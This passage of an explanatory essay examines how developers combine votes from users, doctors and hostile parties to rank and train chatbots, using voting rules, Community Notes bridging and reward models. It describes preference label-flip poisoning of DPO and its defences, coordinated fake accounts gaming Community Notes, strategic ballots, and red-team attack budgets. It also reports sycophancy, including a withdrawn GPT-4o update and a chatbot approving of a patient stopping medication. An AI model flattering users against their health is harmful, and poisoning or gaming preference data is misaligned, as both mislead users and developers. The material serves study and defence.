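The blood pressure ballots show a similar trade-off. With harmonic points, the frank answer leads the flattering one by 84.5 to 72.2. To reverse that order, the company needs 25 ballots that rank flattering, frank, refusal, or 19 if they lie and put the frank answer last. The ordinary Borda count requires 59 and 30. In this example, the harmonic rule cuts the saving from lying from 29 ballots to 6, but makes the result easier to change for a company that can buy more ballots.

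*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests moving in the other direction, towards rules that elect a Condorcet winner, which it argues are less open to manipulation than averaging. How true this is depends on how close the vote is, since nine ballots were enough to reverse the majority contest.

### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody is attacking it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched older leaderboard data for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the GPT-4 models had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

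Tamara Broderick, a co-author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. They could also have voted sincerely, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

The finding mostly shows that the top two models were almost tied. The researchers chose the two votes after seeing the whole dataset, which no attacker can do in advance, and random errors would rarely affect exactly the votes that change the ranking. Sports rankings have the same problem. In a dataset of 109,892 NBA games, removing 17 changed the top team. When two models are almost tied, it is sensible to treat them as equal when choosing between them.

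MT-Bench was much sturdier. Changing its ranking required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think its expert judges and carefully written questions may explain this. It also ranks only six models, and the gaps between models are usually wider when there are fewer of them. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't separate good models from bad ones, and sending specialised prompts to people who can judge them. Confidence ratings would reduce the effect of careless votes but wouldn't stop sabotage, because a saboteur would claim to be certain.

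### Training on labels that may be false

A developer who trains on a fixed set of comparisons may not know who made them. Most methods for handling bad labels assume random errors, which are easier to correct. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true 70–30 split appears as 66–34, and a developer who knows the error rate can calculate the original split. That calculation is unreliable when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, because the errors are no longer random.

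Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, designed a defence that doesn't require finding the false labels. In the type of model they analyse, flipping a label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are. The developer can calculate this amount for every comparison before training. One version of the defence removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, and a softer version reduces their weight instead.

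Yang and colleagues tested both on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit discussions, with 30% of the labels flipped. They describe this as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice. They measured how far the resulting model's choices were from those of a model trained on the true labels, where 0 means no difference.

| Attack | Comparison method | Removing comparisons | Reducing their weight |
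|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the most influential labels | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steers the model towards a chosen behaviour | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

In the first row, the comparison method is ordinary direct preference optimisation. In the second row, all three methods also include a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The defence removed nearly all the damage from the first attack, which targets exactly the comparisons the defence discards. Against the second attack, it improved on the penalty alone by at most 9%.

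The developer also has to guess K, an upper limit on the number of false labels. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the method discards honest votes on very different answers, which are often the most useful votes for training a model. Yang and colleagues found that with smaller attacks, this loss could outweigh the benefit. Their guarantees cover only models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and their experiments with more complex models are preliminary.

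## Can the judgements of opponents improve a ranking?

The capsule company's preferences are reliably bad for patients, so a developer might give its ballots a negative weight, making each vote for an answer count against that answer. The accuracy formula also gives negative weights to judges who are usually wrong. This works if they are honestly mistaken, because they keep voting for the wrong answers, but an adversary who knows its weight is negative votes against the answers it wants to win.

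Among the 100 users and ten doctors, the frank answer beat the flattering one by 59 to 51. Suppose the company controls nine more ballots, each with a weight of −1. If it votes sincerely for the flattering answer, that answer drops to 42 points and the frank answer wins 59 to 42. If it votes for the frank answer instead, the frank answer drops to 50 and the flattering one wins by a single point, the same margin as if the company had cast nine ordinary ballots for the flattering answer.

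An adversary can exploit any fixed weight on its votes except zero. Keeping the weight secret helps only until the company can work it out from the results. The developer could toss a coin for each poll to choose the sign, but then the company's votes would cancel out on average and add only noise.

A negative weight can mislead even when the adversary is sincere, because opponents agree about some things. Patients and the company would both reject an answer that recommends a rival's contaminated capsules. The negative weight would turn the company's rejection into support. (Whether hostile wishes deserve any moral weight is a separate question.)

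### What attackers manage to obtain

An attack gives better evidence than a vote because nobody can fake a successful one. If a tester gets a chatbot to endorse the capsules, the weakness is real whatever the tester's motives. A failed attack is much easier to fake, since a real adversary who finds a weakness can keep quiet and use it later. Developers can avoid this problem by hiring testers and rewarding them for the weaknesses they find.

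To rank systems this way, a developer has the same testers try the same forbidden tasks on each system with the same budget, then compares how many tasks they complete and how much effort they need. The size of the budget can change the order. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and system A has a 1% chance of giving in on each attempt at any of them, while system B always gives in on 5 and never on the others. With one attempt per task, testers would complete about 1 task on A and 5 on B. With 100 attempts per task, they would complete about 63 on A and still only 5 on B.

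| Attempts per task | Tasks completed against A | Tasks completed against B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

System A is safer against someone who tries only once, but far less safe against someone who keeps trying. A single success rate doesn't show this difference, so the developer also needs to report how much effort the attacks took.

Even when no attack succeeds, a lot of doubt remains. If testers fail at every one of 100 randomly chosen tasks, their true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, and more skilled attackers might do better. The tasks also cover only the harms someone thought to list.

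The biggest omission from adversarial tests is usefulness. An attack can show that an answer is dangerous to allow, but not whether the safest answer is any good. In a test of whether a chatbot will endorse the capsules, the refusal would probably come first, although none of the 110 voters ranked it first.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement between camps

Unlike the capsule company, political opponents aren't presumed hostile, so a developer can count their votes directly. With bridging, the developer ranks answers by the approval they get from both opposing camps, instead of by total approval.

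The best-documented example is the algorithm behind Community Notes, X's system of corrections, which volunteers write and rate. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain, the algorithm predicts each rating as

general term + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

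The general term reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall, and the rater's term reflects how lenient that person is. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and their product raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The algorithm learns the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without labels for who is liberal or conservative.

The remaining term belongs to the note itself and serves as its score. The algorithm keeps all the numbers small while still fitting the ratings closely, and the 2022 version penalised the size of the note's term five times as heavily as the size of the viewpoint terms. It therefore favoured explaining approval by a shared viewpoint, where possible, over giving the note a high score.

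Suppose 100 people rate two chatbot answers about taxing the wealthy. Seventy belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and 30 belong to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. The general term is 0.17 and nobody is unusually lenient.

| Answer | Camp of 70 | Camp of 30 | Average of all 100 | Answer's own term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.31 |
| Balanced | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.41 |

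Averaging ranks the one-sided answer higher, but bridging ranks the balanced one higher. The reason is visible when each camp's approval is plotted against its viewpoint and a line is drawn through the two points. At a viewpoint of zero, the line's height is 52.5% for the one-sided answer and 65% for the balanced one. Subtracting the general term from these heights and applying the 2022 penalties gives the scores in the last column. If only the camp of 70 had rated the one-sided answer, its score would have been 0.13, because a shared viewpoint could explain nearly all the approval.

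The result depends on where zero lies. If the larger camp sat at +0.6 and the smaller at −1.4, the same distance apart as before, the one-sided answer would win by 0.46 to 0.42. The algorithm learns these positions, and because it penalises large numbers, it can draw a large camp towards zero. Bridging therefore doesn't automatically protect a minority from a much larger camp.

X publishes a note only if its own term exceeds 0.40. In the table, only the balanced answer exceeds this threshold. The note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters with viewpoints on each side of zero. Meta began with X's algorithm, but its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) describes a newer system that measures helpfulness and consensus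 separately before combining them.

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested whether the notes informed readers or merely pleased them. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", reduced agreement by 22%. Compared with the simpler methods, bridging raised perceived helpfulness by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

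The researchers had used that survey to select the algorithm, which may have inflated the result. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction was 26% and did not differ significantly between the parties. That is still a useful effect, and it suggests that agreement between camps can identify informative notes as well as inoffensive ones.

### Both parties see a political slant in AI answers

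Opponents can also reveal a bias by agreeing that it exists. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions, then asked Americans to compare the answers and judge their slant. The 10,007 participants made 180,126 judgements, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

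Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they judged close to neutral. They saw the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased output.

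The Democrats' judgements are stronger evidence of a leftward slant, because a Republican might see any answer they disagree with as slanted left. But Democrats can recognise a slant without objecting to it, so the result doesn't show that they wanted different answers.

The researchers then told the models to be neutral. People found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to use the model. The drop in perceived slant was especially clear among Republicans, though their interest in using the models rose only modestly. On the death penalty, for example, a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided.

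### Answers that both sides approve of

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply bridging to AI answers more directly in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They rule out any answer if another has higher approval in one camp and at least equal approval in the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the camps.

They asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on policy questions such as gun control and school vouchers, then had each person rate four AI answers without knowing which model had written them. The study covered 20 issues and converted a five-point approval scale to scores from 0 to 1. These are the average scores for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4:

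| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. It received more than 90% of the approval that people gave to an answer arguing their own side, and it ranked first under the researchers' rule on 60% of issues.

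The choice between bridging and averaging matters less here than in the invented tax example. The balanced answer also has the highest average approval unless one camp makes up roughly three-quarters of the voters. This is because people's approval fell much more when an answer argued the opposing side than it rose when an answer argued their own.

The choice matters more when ranking the models' ordinary answers. GPT had the highest average score among liberals, and Claude had the highest among conservatives. Grok's default answers had almost no gap in approval between the two groups (0.60 and 0.61), but both could usually get an answer they liked better from another model. A small gap in approval is therefore not enough for a high rank. A year earlier, people had seen a strong slant in xAI's models. The findings may differ because the models had changed or because approval and perceived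 slant are different.

Bridging already ranks some AI writing outside experiments. X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in late 2025, and human raters judge their notes by the same process as everyone else's. By March 2026, AI accounts had written 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of all notes over seven months, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

The idea is less developed as a training method. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) comes close. Its training set has 500 prompts on helpfulness and 500 on sentiment. On the sentiment prompts, an AI judge scores each answer's political bias from 1 to 5. A balanced score of 3 earns a reward of 4, a score one step away earns 2, and either extreme earns 1. This costs far less than recruiting thousands of people from each camp, but it replaces their approval with an AI judge's rating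 of balance. In Jha's experiment, changing only the format of the verdict reversed many of an AI judge's choices, so a developer would need to check that both camps approve of the trained model.

### Agreement can be bland or false

Two opposing camps can both approve of an answer that tells the reader little or repeats a mistake they share. Stray and colleagues found that people gave balanced answers very low ratings in only 4% of cases, but those who did complained of false balance more often than usual. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers attribute such large drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all.

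Some of these complaints come from people who can't tolerate an opposing view, but others may be right. Hall (2026), in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, warns that models can focus so much on covering every side that users don't learn what is going on, and wants them to be decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall advises Forum AI, a company building expert-based evaluations, so he has an interest in that approach. But he had already acknowledged a similar problem with his own study of slant, which is that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

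Stray and colleagues avoid much of the problem by choosing questions of policy and values. For example, they ask whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. Answers to the capsule question need a medical check before any bridging, because believers and sceptics might both like an answer that says opinions differ on garlic.

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) raises a deeper objection, that true neutrality is neither fully attainable nor always desirable. Balanced approval is open to this objection too, because someone has to choose the issues, the camps and the acceptable gap. But Stray and colleagues claim only that the public needs some widely trusted models, and they accept that other models may openly take a side.

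### Camps can be faked

A rule that rewards agreement between opponents gives attackers a reason to pose as opponents. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X, measured how hard this would be. In simulations, accounts under common control could rate notes so that the algorithm assigned them viewpoints across most of the usual range. When those accounts all supported one note, the algorithm wrongly treated them as a diverse group.

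The researchers scored each note by how many extra ratings it would need to pass the publication threshold, which gives another ranking based on an attacker's effort. Fewer than ten ratings would have been enough to publish 7.0% of the notes with below-median scores, using viewpoints the simulated accounts had reached, or 10.7% using a wider range of viewpoints. Ten accounts and their votes would cost about $30.50.

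These figures are for the core algorithm without X's other defences, such as checks for accounts that repeatedly vote together. X has also added a defence based on this work, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to roughly $3,000.

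Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose all the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and like the note, and then someone at −1 rejects it. The fitted line now rises from left to right, so its height at zero goes up. In such cases the vote has an unintended negative weight, and an attacker can exploit this by voting against the note they want published.

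*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving each rater a weight as well as a viewpoint. Raters gain influence when their ratings, adjusted for ideology, match the note scores learned from everyone's ratings. In simulated attacks on real notes, scores changed substantially less with this method. But the method has no outside standard of quality, so a large enough group of coordinated raters could presumably also shift the scores used to judge raters.

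Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, because bridging gives each camp something like a veto. If everyone in the camp of 30 rejected the balanced tax answer, its score would fall from 0.41 to 0.14, even though 45.5% of all voters still approved of it. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system published no helpful notes once about 12% of raters consistently voted against them. Its filter for unreliable raters failed because the hostile raters had shifted the consensus it used to identify unreliable ones.

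The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the subscribers caused it.

### One dividing line hides others

Community Notes places everyone on a single line, which mostly follows the left–right divide. Stray and colleagues found that many issues fit that line poorly. People's views on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it, and individuals often mixed liberal and conservative positions. A note can therefore win approval from both left and right while one religious group, region or generation rejects it.

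Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second dimension barely improved predictions, reducing the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. Selvam and colleagues warn that extra dimensions might capture tastes in humour or writing style, so that a note would need approval from both people who like jokes and people who don't.

Stray and colleagues instead define the camps separately for each issue by asking people where they stand. This works when the developer knows which disagreement matters. For the blood pressure question, the important divide may be between patients who can easily see a doctor and those who can't afford one, and a survey of political views would miss it.

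### Most notes never get a verdict

By January 2025, people had written 1.85 million notes on X. The algorithm had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, leaving 88.1% undecided. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours before publication, by which time most of a post's audience has usually seen it. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) cites a study of 237,180 sets of posts and reposts, which found that notes reduced sharing once they appeared but often appeared too late to affect a post's most viral stage.

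An undecided note isn't necessarily a bad one. In Truong and colleagues' simulations of realistic rating patterns, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished even when every rater was honest. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* likewise found that accurate, neutral wording did not guarantee a correction would be published.

A developer ranking chatbot answers can avoid some of this delay by paying people from both camps to rate every answer, as Stray and colleagues did. Community Notes instead depends largely on volunteers who rate whatever they come across. More ratings won't help if the camps truly disagree, though. X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to reply, so the developer still needs another rule for when no answer wins approval from both sides.

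## How can the three sources be combined in one procedure?

Suppose a developer has ballots from all three sources on the blood pressure question. The 100 users and ten doctors vote as before, and the company that sells the garlic capsules has hired 12 people to vote its way:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 users | flattering | frank | refusal |
| 40 users | frank | refusal | flattering |
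| 9 users | frank | flattering | refusal |
| 10 doctors | frank | refusal | flattering |
| 12 hired voters | flattering | refusal | frank |

The company prefers the refusal to the frank answer because a refusal at least doesn't tell patients that the capsules can't replace their tablets.

### One pool, or one vote per source

The simplest procedure counts all 122 ballots equally. The flattering answer beats the frank one by 63 to 59 and the refusal by 72 to 50, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Borda count still puts the frank answer first, with 169 points against 135 for the flattering answer and 62 for the refusal.

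A developer who can't tell hired voters from real users has to pool their preferences. Pooling is also the default in training, and Conitzer and colleagues criticise it as an opaque or flawed way to combine the preferences of different groups. It can also cause technical problems. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as text formatting. Writing down the standard behind each preference before training helped to avoid this.

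If the developer knows where the ballots came from, it could give each source one vote. Most users and the hired voters choose flattery, and the doctors choose the frank answer, so flattery wins two to one. The company cast a tenth of the ballots but now controls one of the three votes, and it could have done so with a single hired voter. Without the company, users and doctors tie, and the result depends on how the tie is broken.

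The developer could also let each source report how strongly it supports each answer. These are the average Borda points per ballot:

| Source | Flattering | Frank | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.11 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Doctors | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hired voters | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The frank answer leads by 3.49 to 3.11 when these averages are added together. The doctors' and the company's preferences cancel out exactly on these two answers, so the users' preferences determine which ranks higher. If the same happened on a question where users lean towards a dangerous answer, the doctors' preferences would not stop that answer from ranking first.

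Conitzer and colleagues also mention letting people pass their vote to someone they trust. If three of the 51 users who prefer flattery gave theirs to a doctor, the frank answer would win the pooled majority contest by 62 to 60. The doctors would gain influence with the users' consent. But someone who doesn't realise the question is medical has little reason to give up their vote.

### Vetoes

Suppose each doctor strikes out their last choice and the users rank what remains. All ten doctors strike out the flattering answer, and the users then prefer the frank answer to the refusal by 100 to 0. The frank answer also wins if the users go first. They strike out the refusal, which most of them rank last, and the doctors then choose the frank answer over the flattering one.

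The result changes if the company also gets a veto. The company vetoes the frank answer and the doctors veto the flattering one. Only the refusal is left, so it wins regardless of how the users vote, even though 60 of the 100 users rank it last.

A veto over one answer is also easy to get round. If the developer's list contains two versions of the flattering answer, the doctors can remove only one, and the other beats the frank answer by 51 to 49 among users. Letting doctors strike out every answer they consider dangerous is safer, but then the developer has to decide how many must agree. Suppose each of the ten doctors has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the frank answer, and their errors are independent. If any one doctor can block it, the chance of losing it is 65%. If six must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. The real difference would be smaller, because doctors with shared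 training tend to make the same errors.

Doctors might also veto an answer because they dislike its tone. A developer can at least make such overreach visible by asking them to name the medical risk behind each veto.

### Separate reward models with weights

A veto rules out an answer, however good it is in other respects. A softer approach is to train a separate reward model on each source and take a weighted sum of their scores. The developer can give the company's votes a weight of zero and adjust the balance between users and doctors.

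OpenAI weights the reward signals it uses in training, and a small change in such weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the main signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher than the flattering one, and a signal based on users' approval scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. The frank answer leads by 0.2 points if the weights are 80% and 20%, but trails by 0.2 if they are 70% and 30%. OpenAI suspects that the GPT-4o update it withdrew had weakened the main signal in this way.

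The weights also mean little until the developer puts the scores on a common scale. Because the ten doctors agree about everything, ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no best fit for their preferences, and the spread of their scores depends on the penalty for large scores or on when training stops. A developer might think it had given doctors and users equal weight when the doctors' scores were ten times as spread out as the users'.

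### Helping the worst-off group

A developer could avoid choosing weights by picking the answer whose lowest average score from any source is highest. In the Borda averages above, the frank answer gets 0 from the hired voters and the flattering answer gets 0 from the doctors. The refusal wins because it gets at least 0.40 from every source. Without the company, the frank answer wins easily, because its lowest average is 1.49, from the users.

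If the chatbot can vary its answers, it can do better for the worst-off source than by always refusing. If it gives the frank answer half the time and the flattering answer half the time, every source gets an average of at least 1 point. Under a rule meant to protect the vulnerable, the chatbot would therefore congratulate half the patients for stopping their tablets.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method based on this principle, which works without advance information about who belongs to which group.

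1. Start with a separate reward model for each of a chosen number of groups.
2. Assign each judge to the reward model that best predicts that judge's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the judges assigned to it, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. At each step of training the chatbot, find the group with the lowest average score and adjust the chatbot in that group's favour.

They first showed why one reward model is not enough. With two equally large groups, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority but 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

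They then trained chatbots based on Tulu2-7B for three pairs of groups with different tastes. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answer over the original model's.

| Pair of groups | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
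| 2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

The first group's win rate stayed between 53% and 58%, so helping the second group did the first little harm. However, the second column of the table is the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF learned from evenly divided groups. Two of the three gains in that column are 2 or 3 points, which could be due to chance with only 50 test prompts.

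The method would be risky if the data included hostile judges. Twelve people who always vote for the capsules would be easy to identify as a group. Because they want the opposite of what the doctors want, they would often be the worst-off group, and training would then shift towards their preferences.

The groups' scores also can't be compared directly, because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores within each group's reward model. Adding 10 to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make that group look much better off. The developer has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the original chatbot.

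### Answers in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a chatbot should give each answer about as often as people rank it first. Picking one person's ranking at random and giving their top answer would do this, but developers usually have only pairwise comparisons, and different sets of rankings can produce the same comparisons.

Their method uses an upper limit instead. Anyone who ranks an answer first will vote for it in every contest, so the answer's lowest vote share in any contest is the most first-choice support it could have. In the pool of 122, the limits are 63 for the flattering answer, 59 for the frank one and 12 for the refusal. The chatbot gives the answers in proportion to these limits:

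| Voters | Flattering | Frank | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and doctors | 46.4% | 53.6% | 0% |
| Users, doctors and hired voters | 47.0% | 44.0% | 9.0% |

The hired voters barely increase the flattering answer's share, but they reduce the frank answer's share by almost ten percentage points. Most of that goes to the refusal, even though nobody ranks it first. This error comes from the missing rankings, because the comparisons alone are consistent with 12 people ranking the refusal first.

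Kim and colleagues prove that people who share a favourite can't gain much by lying about the rest of their ranking. If their share of the population is w, they can raise their favourite's probability to at most (w + 1)/2, and usually to much less. Here the flattering answer's 63 supporters could raise its probability from 47.0% to 51.6% by all ranking the frank answer second. The proof doesn't limit what a company can gain by buying more ballots.

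In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional version's choice beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But it gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while the other two methods gave no chance to some films that were people's first choices. The developer can move the method towards majority rule by giving up some proportionality. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every favourite a share of the answers and also always choose the Condorcet winner.

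For the tablets, proportional answers have the same drawback as drawing a ballot at random, because almost half of patients would get the flattering answer even without the company. Conitzer and colleagues mention a gentler way to represent several groups, which is to list a few answers in one reply. That works for holiday ideas, but a list that includes "stopping your tablets was a good choice" would still be dangerous.

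### Choosing a jury

In jury learning (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a model first learns to predict how each individual judge would respond to new material. The developer then allocates 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender or political views. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts their verdicts and reports the median.

A developer could also reserve seats by topic, for example giving some to doctors on medical questions. Suppose a jury chooses between the frank and flattering answers, and every doctor prefers the frank one. With 12 randomly chosen users, the frank answer wins a majority 36% of the time. Replacing two of the users with doctors raises that to 60%, and replacing four raises it to 84%. The system can also find the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the developer's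 choice of jury.

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on online comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average, and theirs missed by 0.61. A version given only people's demographic groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

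The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members found among the original raters, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. The choice of jury therefore matters, but there was no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better.

If the developer can identify the hired voters, it can keep them out by giving them no seats on the jury. A jury doesn't help if they have registered as ordinary users. Whoever assigns the seats also has a great deal of power, although that choice is at least explicit, unlike the influence of whoever happened to label an ordinary dataset.

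### Lotteries that hold up across groups

The robust lotteries of Khalaf and colleagues protect groups without giving them seats. An ordinary maximal lottery does well against any rival in the pooled vote. A robust lottery is the mixture whose worst result is as good as possible when the balance between groups can shift. The developer sets how far it can shift, from not at all, which gives the ordinary lottery, to far enough for a single group to make up the whole electorate.

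With the largest shift, and only users and doctors voting, the robust lottery gives the frank answer 98% of the time and the flattering one 2%. It wins at least 49% of the vote in each group against any alternative. If the hired voters count as a third group, the lottery gives each answer half the time, and is only guaranteed at least 25% of the vote in each group. This does less damage than the ordinary lottery over the pool of 122, which would always give the flattering answer, but half the patients still get bad advice.

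On Arena's votes, the ordinary lottery chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by the language of the prompt and protected the worst-served group, the lottery spread across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two different language groups drawn at random preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time.

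In votes held back for testing, the robust lotteries improved the result for the worst-served groups and slightly worsened it for the best-served ones. The lotteries are useful to a company choosing a set of models for customers in many countries, but less useful for choosing a single answer that every patient should get.

### Sending questions to suitable judges

In all the procedures so far, everyone answers the same question. A developer could instead send medical comparisons to doctors and tone comparisons to users, much as Coyne recommends.

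Sending only the medical comparisons to doctors can save a lot of money. Suppose a doctor's judgement costs $20, a user's costs $1, and 1,200 of 10,000 comparisons depend on medical facts. Having doctors judge the whole set would cost $200,000, while sending the other 8,800 comparisons to users would bring the total down to $32,800. But the system that sorts the questions could easily mistake a message about garlic capsules for a question about food, and if it misses one medical comparison in ten, 120 go to users who can't check them.

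*Hybrid Preferences* (2025) proposes a routing method that sends selected comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. It comes from the same team as MultiPref, the dataset with both crowd and expert judgements, but it routes comparisons between humans and AI, not between users and experts.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, extend this idea by asking whose judgements are most worth buying. Their method estimates the value of a human label as roughly

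expected error of the AI's guess × the person's priority × (how well the labels already represent that person + 0.5)^(−6).

The exponent of −6 comes from one of the two main settings and gives more weight to people the AI understands poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfect labels, someone at 0.8 gets 1.56 times the weight of someone at 0.9. The method estimates the AI's error by comparing its guess with those of three other models. It then obtains the most valuable label, updates the person's score and repeats.

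Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people with known preferences. Using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap between a chatbot trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on true labels. An earlier method, BAL-PM, closed 50–59%. Because the gap was small, the advantage over BAL-PM was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points in how well the chatbot predicted people's preferences.

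Giving one group priority changed the labels much more than it changed the chatbot. When a random tenth of the people had double priority, and the method didn't otherwise favour poorly represented people, that tenth received more than a third of the labels, and the quality of their labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. But in the two datasets where the researchers trained chatbots under four priority settings, no measure of these people's results varied by more than 0.13 points. A developer can't assume that paying for more of a group's votes will make the chatbot serve that group noticeably better.

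This kind of priority also concerns whose preferences the chatbot should learn, not who is right about a drug, so a developer would need a separate way to recognise questions that call for a doctor.

### Tests with real experts

None of these experiments combined real votes from users, experts and adversaries. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judges in their larger tests. Kim and colleagues used film rankings, invented preferences and judgements by GPT-4.1, and Ding and colleagues used invented people and survey data. Khalaf and colleagues used real votes, but divided the voters by language or ethnic group. The moderators in the jury study were experts in moderation, but they decided the jury's makeup and didn't serve on it.

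Experts sometimes check labels that came from elsewhere. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), researchers created a set of AI-generated preferences about counselling replies and had two professional psychotherapists judge 200 of the pairs. One agreed with 184 of the labels and the other with 170, and the therapists agreed with each other 87% of the time. The psychiatrists who scored answers in the study by Jafari and colleagues agreed with each other far less. Choosing the better of two replies may be easier than scoring each one, especially if one reply is clearly worse.

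The check supports using these labels for ordinary counselling replies. It doesn't show what to do when users and therapists disagree, because no users voted.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

Developers combine evidence again when they decide whether a finished model is good enough to release. At this stage some evidence can stop the process, while other evidence only makes a release more or less attractive. OpenAI's account of its process in May 2025 included both kinds:

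| Evidence | Role in the decision |
|---|---|
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Could block a release |
| Tests for false claims and deception | Mostly tracked progress |
| Internal experts' impressions | Informed the decision |
| Users' ratings, choices and usage in a small trial | Informed the decision |

OpenAI ran its safety checks first and then tried the surviving model on users, an order that resembles the expert veto described above. Its hired attackers had a very different role from the capsule company's voters, because a successful attack counted against the model and nobody added the attackers' preferences to the score.

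After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added another veto by promising to let problems of behaviour and personality block a release. But all these vetoes apply to whole models. A model can pass every test and still give the flattering answer to a patient whose question wasn't in the tests.

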